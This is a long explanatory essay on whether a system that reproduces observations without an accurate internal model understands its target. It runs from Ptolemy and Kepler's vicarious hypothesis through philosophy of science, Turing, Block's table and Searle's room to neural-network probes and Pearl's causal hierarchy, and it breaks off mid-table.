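# Saving the phenomenon versus saving the appearance: can a system that works without accurate internal representations count as understanding?

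## Reproducing what is observed and describing what produces it

A model can give right answers about its *target*, such as a planet's motion, a language or a neural network, without describing what makes the target behave as it does. Philosophers have argued over such models for centuries, mostly using astronomy as the example. Neural networks have revived the argument because they predict very well through calculations that people find hard to interpret. *Saving the appearance* means reproducing the target's observed behaviour, whether or not the account given of its cause is true. *Saving the phenomenon* means capturing the process or structure that produces the behaviour. The dispute is over whether a system that only saves the appearance of its target can count as understanding it.

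### Circles on circles

Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars. About every 780 days it slows, stops, moves west for some weeks and then turns east again. Its speed also varies over its 687-day circuit. *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014), a set of lecture notes from a philosophy course at Tufts University, gives its apparent motion as 40 percent faster in Capricorn than in Cancer, on the opposite side of the sky. Greek astronomers wanted to reproduce both irregularities with circular motions.

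They used two circles to reproduce the backward motion. A point travels around the Earth on the larger circle, the deferent, and the planet travels around that point on a smaller circle, the epicycle. The two motions add up on the outer side of the epicycle and oppose each other on the inner side, where the planet goes backward if its motion along the epicycle is the faster of the two.

Rough figures for Mars show that an epicycle can produce retrograde motion. If the deferent's radius is 1, the epicycle's is about 0.656. The epicycle's centre circles the Earth in 687 days, or 0.524 degrees a day, and the line from that centre to Mars turns once a year, or 0.986 degrees a day. When Mars is on the side of the epicycle nearest the Earth, its forward motion is 0.524 and its backward motion is 0.656 × 0.986, or 0.647. Dividing the difference by Mars's distance from the Earth, 0.344, gives an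 apparent backward motion of about a third of a degree a day.

The scheme works because the epicycle reproduces the effect of the Earth's yearly orbit. Ptolemy, who wrote the standard treatise in the second century AD, took the Earth to be at rest, so his epicycle for Mars represents the Earth's real motion as a motion of Mars.

Fourier analysis, developed long after Ptolemy, shows that a sum of steady circular motions, each turning a whole number of times per period, can approximate any smooth, repeating path as closely as one likes. Each added circle brings a new radius and starting angle to adjust. Enough circles will fit the path whatever moves the planet, so the fit alone is no evidence about the cause. Ptolemy did not work this way, and historians have found no trace in medieval planetary theory of the piled-up epicycles of popular legend. To account for a planet's uneven speed, Ptolemy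 shifted the deferent's centre away from the Earth and introduced the equant, an off-centre point from which the motion along the deferent looks uniform. He put the centre exactly halfway between the Earth and the equant.

### Right directions, wrong distances

Johannes Kepler's work on Mars, published in 1609, contains a clear example of a model that predicts one thing very accurately but is false. A chart in Physics Today (2011) shows that in 1593 Mars was nearly five degrees, about ten times the width of the full Moon, from where tables based on Copernicus placed it. Kepler had Tycho Brahe's observations, which were accurate to about two arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree).

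Kepler needed the direction of Mars as seen from the Sun. An observer on the Earth can measure this directly only at opposition, when the Earth passes between the Sun and Mars and the directions from the Earth and the Sun coincide. Kepler worked out twelve oppositions from Tycho's records. He then assumed a circular orbit with the Sun off-centre and an equant on the other side of the centre, and unlike Ptolemy he let the spacing of the three points vary. That left four unknowns: the two spacings, the direction of the line through the points, and the time at which Mars passes aphelion, its farthest point from the Sun. Four oppositions are enough to determine these, but Kepler had no direct way to solve for them, so he guessed, computed and adjusted through some seventy trials.

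In the resulting model, the centre of the orbit was 0.11332 of the orbit's radius from the Sun, and the equant was 0.07232 beyond the centre, or 0.18564 from the Sun. Kepler then tested the model on the eight oppositions he had not used to build it, and it was about as accurate as the observations. According to *Kepler's Astronomia Nova*, the average error was around 50 arcseconds and the largest was 2 arcminutes 12 arcseconds.

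The model was also wrong, as measurements of Mars's latitude showed. Latitude is the angle at which Mars appears above or below the plane of the Earth's orbit. Mars's orbit tilts by a little under two degrees to that plane, and the closer Mars is to the Earth, the larger the tilt makes this angle look. Given the tilt and the distance from the Earth to the Sun, Kepler could use the latitude to solve the triangle of Sun, Earth and Mars and find how far away Mars was. *From Kepler to Ptolemy 26* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, recounts that these distances required an offset between the Sun and the centre of the orbit of 0.08000 to 0.09943. The model's fitted value of 0.11332 is well outside that range. Sightings away from opposition, when the orbit is seen from the side, also put the centre near the midpoint between the Sun and the equant, an offset of about 0.093. The model therefore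 misplaces Mars by about 2 percent of its distance from the Sun at the planet's farthest and nearest points.

Kepler tried the obvious repair and moved the centre to the midpoint. The distances came out roughly right, but the directions were off by as much as eight arcminutes. Ptolemy had claimed no accuracy finer than ten arcminutes, as Kepler noted in a passage reproduced on the website Kepler's Discovery. Older data therefore could not have counted against the model. Tycho's data were precise enough for Kepler to conclude that the circle, the equant or both had to be abandoned, and the orbit turned out to be an ellipse.

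How can a false model give such good directions? Write *M* for the angle Mars would have covered since its nearest point to the Sun if it moved at a steady rate, and *e* for the eccentricity of the ellipse, a measure of how far off-centre the Sun lies. To second order in *e*, the true direction from the Sun is

*M* + 2*e* sin *M* + (5/4)*e*² sin 2*M*.

For a circle with the Sun at distance *a* from the centre and the equant at distance *b* on the other side, it is

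*M* + (*a* + *b*) sin *M* + ½*a*(*a* + *b*) sin 2*M*.

The two agree if *a* + *b* = 2*e* and *a* = (5/4)*e*, which makes the ratio of *a* to *b* five to three. Kepler had come close to this ratio by trial. But the true distance at the farthest point is (1 + *e*) times the radius, and the circle gives (1 + *a*) times the radius, so the distance there is correct only if *a* = *e*, and no circle can meet both conditions. Setting *a* = *e* makes the last term too small by a quarter of *e*², which for Mars is about 7.4 arcminutes, close to Kepler's eight.

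Kepler could not have exposed the fault by collecting more directions at opposition, because distance does not affect them. He still used the model in place of observations whenever he needed the direction of Mars from the Sun, which it gave with excellent accuracy. This use as a stand-in is why it is called the "vicarious hypothesis".

### What the phrase has meant

The Greek expression is *sōzein ta phainomena*, where *phainomena* means "things that appear". Gabbani (2024) finds two occurrences in the astronomer Hipparchus and related wordings in Aristotle. Bodnár, in *Sôzein ta phainomena* (2012), takes the phrase to describe an account that is faithful to the phenomena and does not overrule or discard them. On that reading, the phrase sets a condition on a good account but leaves open whether the account should also be true of what lies behind the appearances.

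The phrase "saving the phenomena" owes much of its modern use to the French physicist and historian Pierre Duhem, whose 1908 book appeared in English as *To save the phenomena* (1969). Duhem held that the major Greek astronomers treated their circles as devices for calculation, a view now called instrumentalism. Part of the case for this view rested on a mathematical equivalence that Hipparchus had noticed. An epicycle on a deferent centred on the Earth can produce exactly the same path as a single off-centre circle, so astronomers could not tell by observation which of the two was in the sky.

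This account has not held up well as history. Ragep (1990), in *Duhem, the Arabs, and the History of Cosmology*, reviews the objections of the classicist G. E. R. Lloyd. One is that Ptolemy wrote a second work, the *Planetary Hypotheses*, in which he turned the circles into physical bodies. By 1914 Duhem knew of that work and had given up much of his thesis, though he went on repeating parts of it. Ptolemy's circles are still a fair example of saving the appearance, even though Ptolemy himself is a poor example of someone content to do only that.

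Ursus, a rival of Tycho's, said outright that astronomical hypotheses are mere calculating devices. In a reply written shortly before his work on Mars, Kepler argued that two hypotheses may agree in their geometry and yet each "will have its own peculiar corollary in the physical realm", where further evidence might distinguish them. The Mars distances later provided such evidence.

*The Scientific Image* (1980), by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, is the most careful recent defence of a view in this family, constructive empiricism. It holds that science aims at theories that are *empirically adequate*, and that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate. Roughly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, a theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true, or in van Fraassen's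 words, if it "saves the phenomena". In the exact definition, a theory is a family of mathematical structures, certain parts of which are candidates for representing what people can observe. The theory is adequate if the structures described in measurement reports match such parts in at least one member of the family. A scientific realist also requires the theory to be literally true, including what it says about atoms and fields.

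Van Fraassen's standard of empirical adequacy covers all actual observable phenomena, including those that nobody ever observes. The vicarious hypothesis fails it, since latitudes are as observable as longitudes. Kepler's example therefore shows how easily success with one kind of observation can be mistaken for empirical adequacy, not that an empirically adequate theory can be false. The philosopher Gideon Rosen raised the related objection that the evidence at any moment fits "adequate to everything observable" no better than "adequate to everything observed so far". Anyone who refuses to believe in atoms because the evidence fits rival theories equally well should, by the same reasoning, refuse to believe that a theory is empirically adequate. Van Fraassen can answer that his view concerns the aim of science and does not rest on that argument, and that believing a theory is adequate is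 in any case less risky than believing it is true.

In *Saving the Phenomena*, James Bogen and James Woodward (1988) argue against the idea that theories account for observations. They separate *data* from *phenomena*, using the melting point of lead as an example. Repeated thermometer readings of the same sample vary because the purity of the lead, the workings of the thermometer and the observer's timing all affect the result. These readings are the data, which an experimenter uses to estimate the phenomenon, that lead melts at about 327 degrees Celsius. A theory of molecular structure may explain that figure, but it could not explain why one particular reading was a fraction of a degree too high.

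For Bogen and Woodward, a phenomenon is a stable feature of the world that scientists infer from data and usually cannot observe, as distinct from the mechanism that produces it. Bogen (2009), in *'Saving the Phenomena' and Saving the Phenomena*, went further and argued that nobody can save even the regularities without commitments about causal mechanisms. This is close to the sense of "saving the phenomenon" given at the start.

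The contrast between appearance and phenomenon is a modern convention with no basis in the Greek. Translators render *phainomena* as either word, and Ragep uses the two interchangeably. Van Fraassen's *Science as Representation* (2004) draws a different distinction, within what is observable. There, phenomena are observable processes, such as the planets' motions in space, and appearances are the contents of measurements, such as how those motions look from a particular place. In the literature, "saving the phenomena" usually means what "saving the appearance" means here.

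### Networks that predict, and two questions about them

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes each sum through a fixed curve, and hands the results to the next layer. Engineers train the network to predict by showing it an input, comparing its output with the right answer, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this over a very large number of examples. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) points out that training optimises such networks for accurate outputs, not for recovering the true mechanism. The paper likens them to the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek geared device for astronomical prediction.

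The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* also draws on Ptolemaic astronomy, comparing it with a network that predicts the firing of brain cells but leaves open what the circuit computes. The article repeats the legend of stacked epicycles. It also remarks that accuracy barely improved when Newton replaced the old system, but omits Kepler, whose tables had already cut the errors for Mars from degrees to arcminutes. *Machine Learning and Theory Ladenness* (2024) draws its parallel with *phenomenological models* in physics, such as a convenient formula fitted to measurements of particle collisions without assuming any physical structure behind them.

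The comparison has limits, because a network may learn the true mechanism even though training does not require it. Modelling the cause well is one way to predict well. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that an accurate prediction may reflect a genuine causal structure, a stable correlation that nobody has explained, or an accident of the training data. *Simulating is not always understanding* (2026), a paper on models of living cells, argues that predictive success alone does not address the causal question. That seems right for success on familiar cases, but it is much less clear whether it holds for every kind of success.

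Whether a system understands its target is easily confused with whether we understand the system. *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?* (2024) raises the first question about a program that accurately predicts and controls a robot arm: does the program "understand" the arm? The two questions can have different answers. Kepler completely understood the vicarious hypothesis, including its four parameters, but it misdescribed Mars. A network might contain a correct account of planetary motion in a form that no physicist can read. When researchers explain a network, the network becomes the target and their explanation becomes the model, which can also reproduce the outputs while misdescribing the workings.

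Much of the evidence on both questions concerns *internal representations*, which are states inside a system that vary with some feature of the target and that the system uses. Suppose engineers train a network to predict where Mars will appear in the sky, and some pattern in its middle layers varies with the planet's distance. The network represents distance if its later layers use that pattern to compute the output, but a correlation alone, however strong, is not enough. A *world model* is a broader internal representation that covers the target's states and how they change, and that the system uses to predict or act. Researchers can rarely tell from outputs alone whether a network has one, because networks with very different weights can perform equally well.

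A *probe* is a tool for finding candidate internal representations. Researchers leave the trained network unchanged, record its internal activity on many inputs, and train a second, much smaller predictor to estimate a chosen quantity from the record. Often this predictor is only a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units. If the probe gives the right distance to Mars on inputs it was not trained on, the activity carries information about distance, but the network may not use that information. A complex probe may also compute the distance itself from other information in the record, so researchers prefer simple ones.

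To find out whether the network uses the pattern, researchers need an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the system's internal state. In the example, they would alter the activity so that the probe reads a greater distance, then let the remaining layers run. If the predicted position shifts as it should for a more distant Mars, the network uses the pattern as a measure of distance, as the probe suggested. If nothing changes, the network probably does not rely on the pattern, at least for that prediction. Interventions can also mislead. A crude one may push the network into a state that no real input would produce, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works.

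The last term, *out of distribution*, describes a case unlike those on which a system was trained. Engineers routinely test a network on data held back from training, which guards against one that has merely memorised its examples, but these data resemble the rest of the collection they came from. Kepler's vicarious hypothesis passed a test of this sort on his eight spare oppositions but failed on the sightings from the side, which were out of distribution. Researchers have since trained networks on simulated orbits, and MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) opens with the step from Kepler's laws to Newton's laws, which carried over from planets to cannonballs and tides. What counts as unlike is a matter of judgement, and it can be hard to say which cases are new to a network trained on a large part of the internet.

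## The view that working is enough

On the *ability account*, understanding is the ability to do things such as predict, solve problems, answer questions or use words properly. A system's inner workings matter only so far as they affect what it can do. Kepler's vicarious hypothesis, which gave the direction of Mars correctly but its distance wrongly, is compatible with this account, because a model that gets only the direction right can do less than one that gets both right.

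People usually judge one another's understanding by performance. A teacher decides whether a pupil understands gravitation by setting problems, without looking inside the pupil's brain. If a scan somehow showed Newton's law encoded there, but the pupil kept misapplying it, most teachers would say the pupil did not understand it.

### Tests, uses and skills

The best-known precedent is the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing considered the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless" to deserve discussion, and offered the test as a more precise alternative. Many readers have taken it for a definition of thinking. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing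 Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) thinks this is a misreading, because Turing meant passing to be sufficient but not necessary for intelligence. Turing said on the radio in 1952 that asking whether a machine could pass was not the same as asking whether it thinks, but was "near enough for our present purposes".

*Machine understanding*, a review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), explains that Ludwig Wittgenstein identified the meaning of a word with its use in a language. Later writers extended this to understanding, so that a person understands "bottle" if they can use the word appropriately in different contexts. Wittgenstein denied that this requires any particular representation in the head.

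The philosopher Henk de Regt has developed a detailed account of scientific understanding as a skill. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) recounts that Carl Hempel, who helped found the modern philosophy of explanation, had dismissed understanding as a psychological by-product. For de Regt, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can model it with a theory that is intelligible to them. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarizes his view that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can reason qualitatively about its consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who finds Newton's theory intelligible can tell at once that a stone dropped on the Moon will fall less far in a second than one dropped on the Earth.

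De Regt adapted this criterion from Werner Heisenberg, whose quantum theory of the 1920s used matrices. Erwin Schrödinger called the theory unintelligible because nobody could use it to picture an atom. De Regt treats picturing as one tool among several, and one that some scientists can do without. On his view, whether a theory is intelligible therefore depends on who is using it and what they have learned to do.

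De Regt and colleagues have turned the idea into a benchmark for people and machines, in which experts judge answers to three kinds of question: what is the case, why it is the case, and what would happen if things were different. But in a 2025 episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, de Regt hesitated to call success on the benchmark real understanding. The benchmark covers only answers, so it drops the requirement that the system have an intelligible theory, which de Regt considers crucial. De Regt therefore supports the ability account only in part.

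*Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) states the account without such reservations: a system understands a task if it performs the task well enough. The paper also describes the field's awkward habit of changing its test once machines pass it. Researchers used chess as a stand-in for understanding for nearly fifty years, then replaced it with something harder when machines mastered it. Anyone who holds an ability account needs to say beforehand which abilities count.

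### Competence without a model inside

Turing's test leaves open how a machine might pass. In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that much intelligent behaviour needs no central model of the world. A typical robot of the time used its sensors to build a description of the room, planned a route through that description, and only then moved. Brooks built robots in layers that linked sensing to movement much more directly. The lowest layer steered the robot away from anything its sonar detected nearby. The next gave it a new random heading every few seconds, and a third sent it toward distant places. The robot could move around a cluttered room without first building a description of what was in it.

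Brooks objected to traditional AI's demand for an objective model in which the system gives every object its own entry and tracks it over time. Critics misread this as a rejection of all internal representation, and Brooks later complained about the misreading in a passage quoted in the historical review *Intelligence without Representation*.

In *Intelligence without representation*, Hubert Dreyfus (2002) claims that learning and skilful action require neither mental representations nor interpretable brain representations. A novice driver follows a rule, such as shifting into second gear at ten miles an hour. With practice the driver goes by the sound of the engine, and an expert slows for an off-ramp without calculating anything. Chess players develop in the same way. Excellent players can move every five to ten seconds with little loss of quality, and by one estimate a master can distinguish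 roughly 50,000 types of position. Dreyfus concludes that experts have stopped using the rules and instead make ever finer distinctions between situations, each with its own response. Neural networks seemed a good model of this because training changes the strengths of their connections rather than storing particular memories.

The argument is most convincing when a system can observe what it is dealing with. A driver can see the bend in the road, but someone predicting where Mars will be next March cannot observe its future position. It is also unclear whether neural networks support Dreyfus, because a network that stores no individual memories may still have internal representations. Fluent performance cannot show whether it does, though probes and interventions can help.

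Dreyfus also acknowledged that any two situations are alike in indefinitely many ways, so a network trained on examples may pick up a similarity that no human would. When it then gives an odd answer to a new input, one can say either that it failed to generalise or that it was already following a different pattern, which matches the expected one on the training examples.

### A table and an equation

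Chen and colleagues have a simple example of two systems that do about equally well for very different reasons. Both take a number of seconds and return the distance that an object has fallen. One looks up the answer in a table of measurements made at particular times, such as one second and two seconds. The other computes

*d* = 0.5*gt*²,

where *d* is the distance, *t* the time and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared. On the same test the table is right on 83 percent of the inputs and the equation on 76 percent. The equation does worse because it ignores air resistance, which affected the measurements in the table.

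If understanding were just the score on that test, the table would understand falling objects better than the equation, because it scored higher. Hardly anyone will want to accept this, and an ability account can avoid it, because a test only samples an ability. For a time of 1.5 seconds, the equation gives 11.0 metres, while a table with entries only for whole seconds gives nothing. Chen and colleagues point out that someone who cares about generalisation can therefore prefer the equation, which gives an answer for any time, without looking inside either system.

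One could let the table estimate distances between its entries. In a vacuum an object falls 4.9 metres in one second and 19.6 in two, and a straight line between those entries gives 12.3 metres at 1.5 seconds, more than a metre too far. A parabola through three neighbouring entries would give the correct distance, but a system that fits parabolas is computing a quadratic in *t*, much as the equation does. The ability account easily accommodates this, since the improved table can do more and the account therefore gives it more credit.

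Deciding which new cases to test is harder. A skydiver whose speed levels off at about 55 metres a second falls roughly 345 metres in ten seconds, but the equation gives 490. It is unclear whether the equation counts as understanding falling objects in general or only objects falling in a vacuum. More tests can narrow the possibilities, but any finite set of results is consistent with several different abilities. Chen and colleagues consider this a major challenge for ability accounts and one reason researchers look inside the system.

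### A table with nothing missing

Testing times outside the table works only if the table leaves some out. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined a complete table of conversations. A team of programmers, with all the time it needs, lists every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's remarks are all sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After each reply from the judge, the machine keeps only the conversations that match everything so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence.

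This machine would pass any hour-long Turing test. Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness in its replies belongs to its programmers. If that is right, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. Block allowed that Martians whose mental processes were quite different from ours could be fully intelligent, and his argument excludes only processes like the table's. He was writing about intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, but the example counts equally against the idea that understanding a language is just the ability to reply sensibly.

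Could there be such a table? Take conversations of only 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 20,000. With 20,000 choices for each word, the number of possible exchanges is

20,000¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³⁰.

The universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms, so at one entry per atom the table would use them up by the nineteenth word. Most of these strings are gibberish, but even if only 100 words could sensibly come next at each point, 10²⁰⁰ conversations would remain. Block's own rough figure for an hour was 10¹⁵⁰⁰. Computer scientist Stuart Shieber's *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) reports a calculation, based on the information capacity of space and time, that a machine relying on memorised answers could pass a test of no more than a few seconds.

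Block expected this reply and thought it irrelevant. He held that a claim about what intelligence is must be true in every possible case, so a counterexample need only be logically possible. The philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot answer, in a passage McDermott quotes, that Turing never made such a claim. They say he needed only the claim that, in the actual world, machines that do well on the test think. The table cannot exist in the actual world, so it is not a counterexample to that claim.

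Both sides seem to be right, but about different claims. In a 2018 lecture at the University of Oxford, Peter Millican distinguished the idea that behaviour defines intelligence from the idea that it is strong evidence of intelligence. The physical impossibility of a complete lookup table is a good defence of the second idea. Any table anyone could build would leave out nearly every possible question, so it would soon fail on new ones, and a system that keeps answering them must be doing something cleverer than looking things up. But the ability account is a view of what understanding consists in, so it is a claim of the first kind, and the table's physical impossibility does not defend it. Millican still warns against putting much weight on examples so far from reality. One could equally "prove" that grandmaster chess takes no intelligence by imagining a fifty-line program that plays it.

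A defender might amend the account so that a system understands if it performs well without an explosion in the storage or search it needs. Block replied that this concedes his point, because the amendment is a condition on internal processing. That seems fair, but the concession is small, because the amendment excludes giant lookup tables and leaves open whether the system must represent its target accurately.

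McDermott goes further and denies that the table is obviously unintelligent. Programmers often speed up software by computing results in advance and storing them. If a program could model a human mind, they could in principle do this for every input possible within an hour. The result would be Block's table, produced without a team of writers, and it is hard to say at which step the understanding was lost. This weakens Block's appeal to the cleverness of the programmers, but it does not show that the table understands. A printed multiplication table does no multiplying, even if a calculator produced it.

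### Searle's room

John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980, uses rules instead of stored answers. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a set of instructions in English. Chinese speakers pass in written questions. The person looks up the characters by shape and passes back whatever characters the instructions specify, and the replies make perfect sense to the people outside. Searle observed that the person does everything a computer following the same instructions would do, yet still understands no Chinese. He concluded that following formal rules cannot by itself give symbols meaning. He was arguing against what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* calls strong AI, the view that intelligent action by a machine can be real intelligence.

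Defenders of machine understanding reply that the person is only part of a system that also includes the instructions and stored symbols. The whole system handles Chinese intelligently, and perhaps it understands Chinese too. Searle answered that the system has no more means than the person of getting from the shapes of symbols to their meanings. The Oxford lecture borrows Copeland's rejoinder that if Bill the cleaner has never sold pyjamas to Korea, it doesn't follow that his company never has. Searle therefore needs another reason to deny that the whole system understands. Others would connect the room to cameras and limbs to give its symbols some link to the things they stand for. Searle thought the cameras would only deliver more symbols. Anyone impressed by Brooks's robots will give that link more weight, because a robot that fetches the bottle when asked has acted on the word.

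If Searle's argument works, it counts against far more than the ability account. The person in the room could be following any program, including one with a detailed and accurate model of the conversation's subject, and would still understand no Chinese. So the room gives no reason to prefer an account based on internal representations. Block's table does give a reason, because it has none of the structure that such an account requires.

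### Proofs that nobody had written

The best current evidence for the ability account comes from mathematics. In autumn 2026, AI systems settled several problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Andreas Maier describes one of them in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). In October, OpenAI published a method for multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers in about *n*^2.25 arithmetic operations, and outside researchers have since proved for themselves that it works. An AI-generated proof that OpenAI released in November established that no method can do better. Many researchers had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

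In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The result implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of its input than an ordinary computer needs. The company's research system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, has verified the proof. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

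Producing a proof may not be prediction at all. A predicted position for Mars can be right when the reasons behind it are wrong, as Kepler's directions were. A proof, however, consists of its reasons, and it fails if any line does not follow from earlier lines or accepted facts. A line-by-line reproduction of a valid proof is therefore also a valid proof, and the theorem is as secure as if a person had written the proof. So the contrast between saving the appearance and saving the phenomenon hardly applies to the proof itself.

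The distinction between understanding and appearing to understand still applies to the system that wrote the proof. A student can copy out a proof without understanding it. Block describes a chess player who takes on two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, and who seems brilliant until someone notices. But nobody had a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture for the system to copy. The system also could not have tried strings of symbols at random until Lean accepted one. A proof of only 1,000 symbols, from an alphabet of 50, is one of about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ possible strings, so the arithmetic that rules out Block's table also rules out blind search. Something in the system must steer it toward steps that are likely to work.

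On the ability account, that capacity is mathematical understanding, and these results are about as strong a demonstration of it as one could ask for. A further test of this ability would be De Regt's third sort of question, which here is whether the system can say which assumptions the proof needs and what goes wrong without them. A correct proof does not guarantee good answers to that. Someone who thinks understanding lies in internal representations will want to know what inside the system guided it to the proof, and the finished proof does not reveal this.

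### Using what nobody can interpret

The dispute matters less to scientists who use a network only to find promising ideas. The philosopher Eamon Duede argues that they can make discoveries with a network that nobody can interpret, provided that they establish the result by other means. Duede relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which people look for promising ideas, and the context of justification, in which they show that an idea is right. If the network is used only in discovery, its opacity has no bearing on whether the eventual finding is sound.

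One of Duede's cases is the work of Alex Davies and colleagues on knots in 2021. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's signature, a whole number from algebra, and certain geometrical measurements of the knot, but had little idea what it was. The researchers trained a network to predict the signature from the measurements, and it was right about 78 percent of the time, much better than chance. They then calculated how sensitive its error was to each input, and three inputs stood out. The mathematicians used these three to construct a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured how it relates to the signature. They found counterexamples, revised the conjecture and proved it. The proof does not depend on the network, so it would be just as valid if the network had been right by accident.

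Duede's other case, which does not end in a proof, is a network that Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained in 2018 to forecast where aftershocks follow large earthquakes. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect forecasting scores 1, the best existing theory scored 0.583 and the network scored 0.85. The researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found that three measures of stress in the ground, which geophysicists had not thought relevant, accounted for nearly all the variation in its forecasts. Geophysicists can use those measures in a better theory and test it against physical principles and new earthquakes without asking whether the network represents stress.

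Duede does not extend this defence to outputs that people accept as findings in their own right. A doctor who acts on a network's diagnosis has no separate proof of it and can rely only on the network's past record, which is a guide to this patient only if the patient is like the earlier ones.

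## The view that understanding needs an accurate internal model

On the *model account*, a system understands its target if it has the right internal representations of how the target works. A doctor who knows how a disease works, for example, need not rely on a network's record with past patients and can sometimes tell that a new patient is unlike them. On this account, good performance is evidence of understanding but is not understanding itself.

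### A small-scale model in the head

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thinking predicts events by imitating them. Someone planning a bridge translates the bridge and its load into words or numbers, works out what follows, and translates the result back into an expectation about the real bridge. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives in its head, choose the best, and react to a danger before it arrives.

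Craik thought that machines already did something similar. He defined a model as a physical system with a "relation-structure" similar to that of the process it imitates, so it works in the same way but need not look the same. Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, is a set of pulleys on levers that adds oscillations of different frequencies, so that their sum rises and falls as the tide does at a particular place.

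Epicycles also work by adding up regular motions, so the tide predictor shows how loose Craik's definition is. The predictor models only part of what produces the tide. Its frequencies come from the motions of the Moon and the Sun, which cause the tides, but its operators fitted the size of each oscillation to past records from the port. If engineers then dredged the harbour, the old settings would be wrong, and nobody could work out the correct ones from the machine itself.

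Later writers have set stricter requirements. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, define world models as causal abstractions that preserve the structure of real things and processes. The parts of such a representation relate to one another as the corresponding parts of the thing it represents do. If a library stands between a station and a river, its symbol on a street map lies between theirs. In a causal model, if pushing one object moves another, changing the first object's representation must change the second's to match. A later version of the definition, which Chen and colleagues quote, describes world models as "structure-preserving, behaviorally efficacious representations", adding the condition that the representation must affect what the system does.

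Yildirim and Paul distinguish two kinds of knowledge. A system has *instrumental knowledge* if it can perform a wide range of tasks, and *worldly knowledge* if it uses a world model to grasp what a statement is about. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box ten times out of ten. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it wrongly chose the cube on the sphere eight times out of ten. The physics is the same in both questions, so a system using a model of how objects roll and balance should answer both alike, but one that relies on how often phrases occur together might not. Newer systems have since replaced GPT-4, so the example illustrates the distinction but is little evidence of what language models can do now.

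The model account also distinguishes the table of falling distances from the equation *d* = 0.5*gt*². When air resistance is negligible, the two can give exactly the same answers for the times in the table. But Chen and colleagues point out that only the equation explicitly represents how distance depends on time. The model account therefore gives a reason to favor the equation before anyone tries a new input, and explains why the equation will do better on new inputs.

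Many philosophers would describe this as knowing how one thing depends on another. But knowledge usually requires belief, and whether any AI system has beliefs is controversial. Chen and colleagues suggest extending such views to machines by requiring only representations with the same causal or explanatory content.

### Two models that fit the same records

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation explains why the representation would have to be causal, even if one that fits every observation predicts just as well. Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on the scheme, illustrates with everyday cases. Questions of *association* concern what one observation suggests about another. For example, sales records are enough to show that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Questions of *intervention* concern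 what would happen if someone acted, for instance by doubling a price. Past sales are not enough to answer that, because customers may react to the new price. *Counterfactual* questions concern how a past case would have gone if something had been different, such as whether a headache would have lasted without the aspirin.

An intervention in this sense changes the target. The interventions on neural networks described earlier follow the same logic, with the network as the target.

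Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) define the levels mathematically in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. A *structural causal model* has background variables with given probabilities and, for each observed variable, a rule that determines its value from other variables. To represent an intervention on a variable, they replace its rule with a constant and keep the other rules unchanged. P(recovery | treated) is the probability of recovery among patients who happened to take a treatment, while P(recovery | do(treat)) is the probability of recovery if everyone were given it.

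One of their examples has only two variables, treatment and recovery. Suppose the records show that half the patients were treated, and that half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recovered. Each of the four combinations then makes up a quarter of the total. Here are two models that produce exactly these records.

| What the records show | Share | If treated, model A | If treated, model B |
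|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, recovered | 1/4 | recovers | recovers |
| Treated, not recovered | 1/4 | does not recover | does not recover |
| Untreated, recovered | 1/4 | recovers | recovers |
| Untreated, not recovered | 1/4 | does not recover | recovers |

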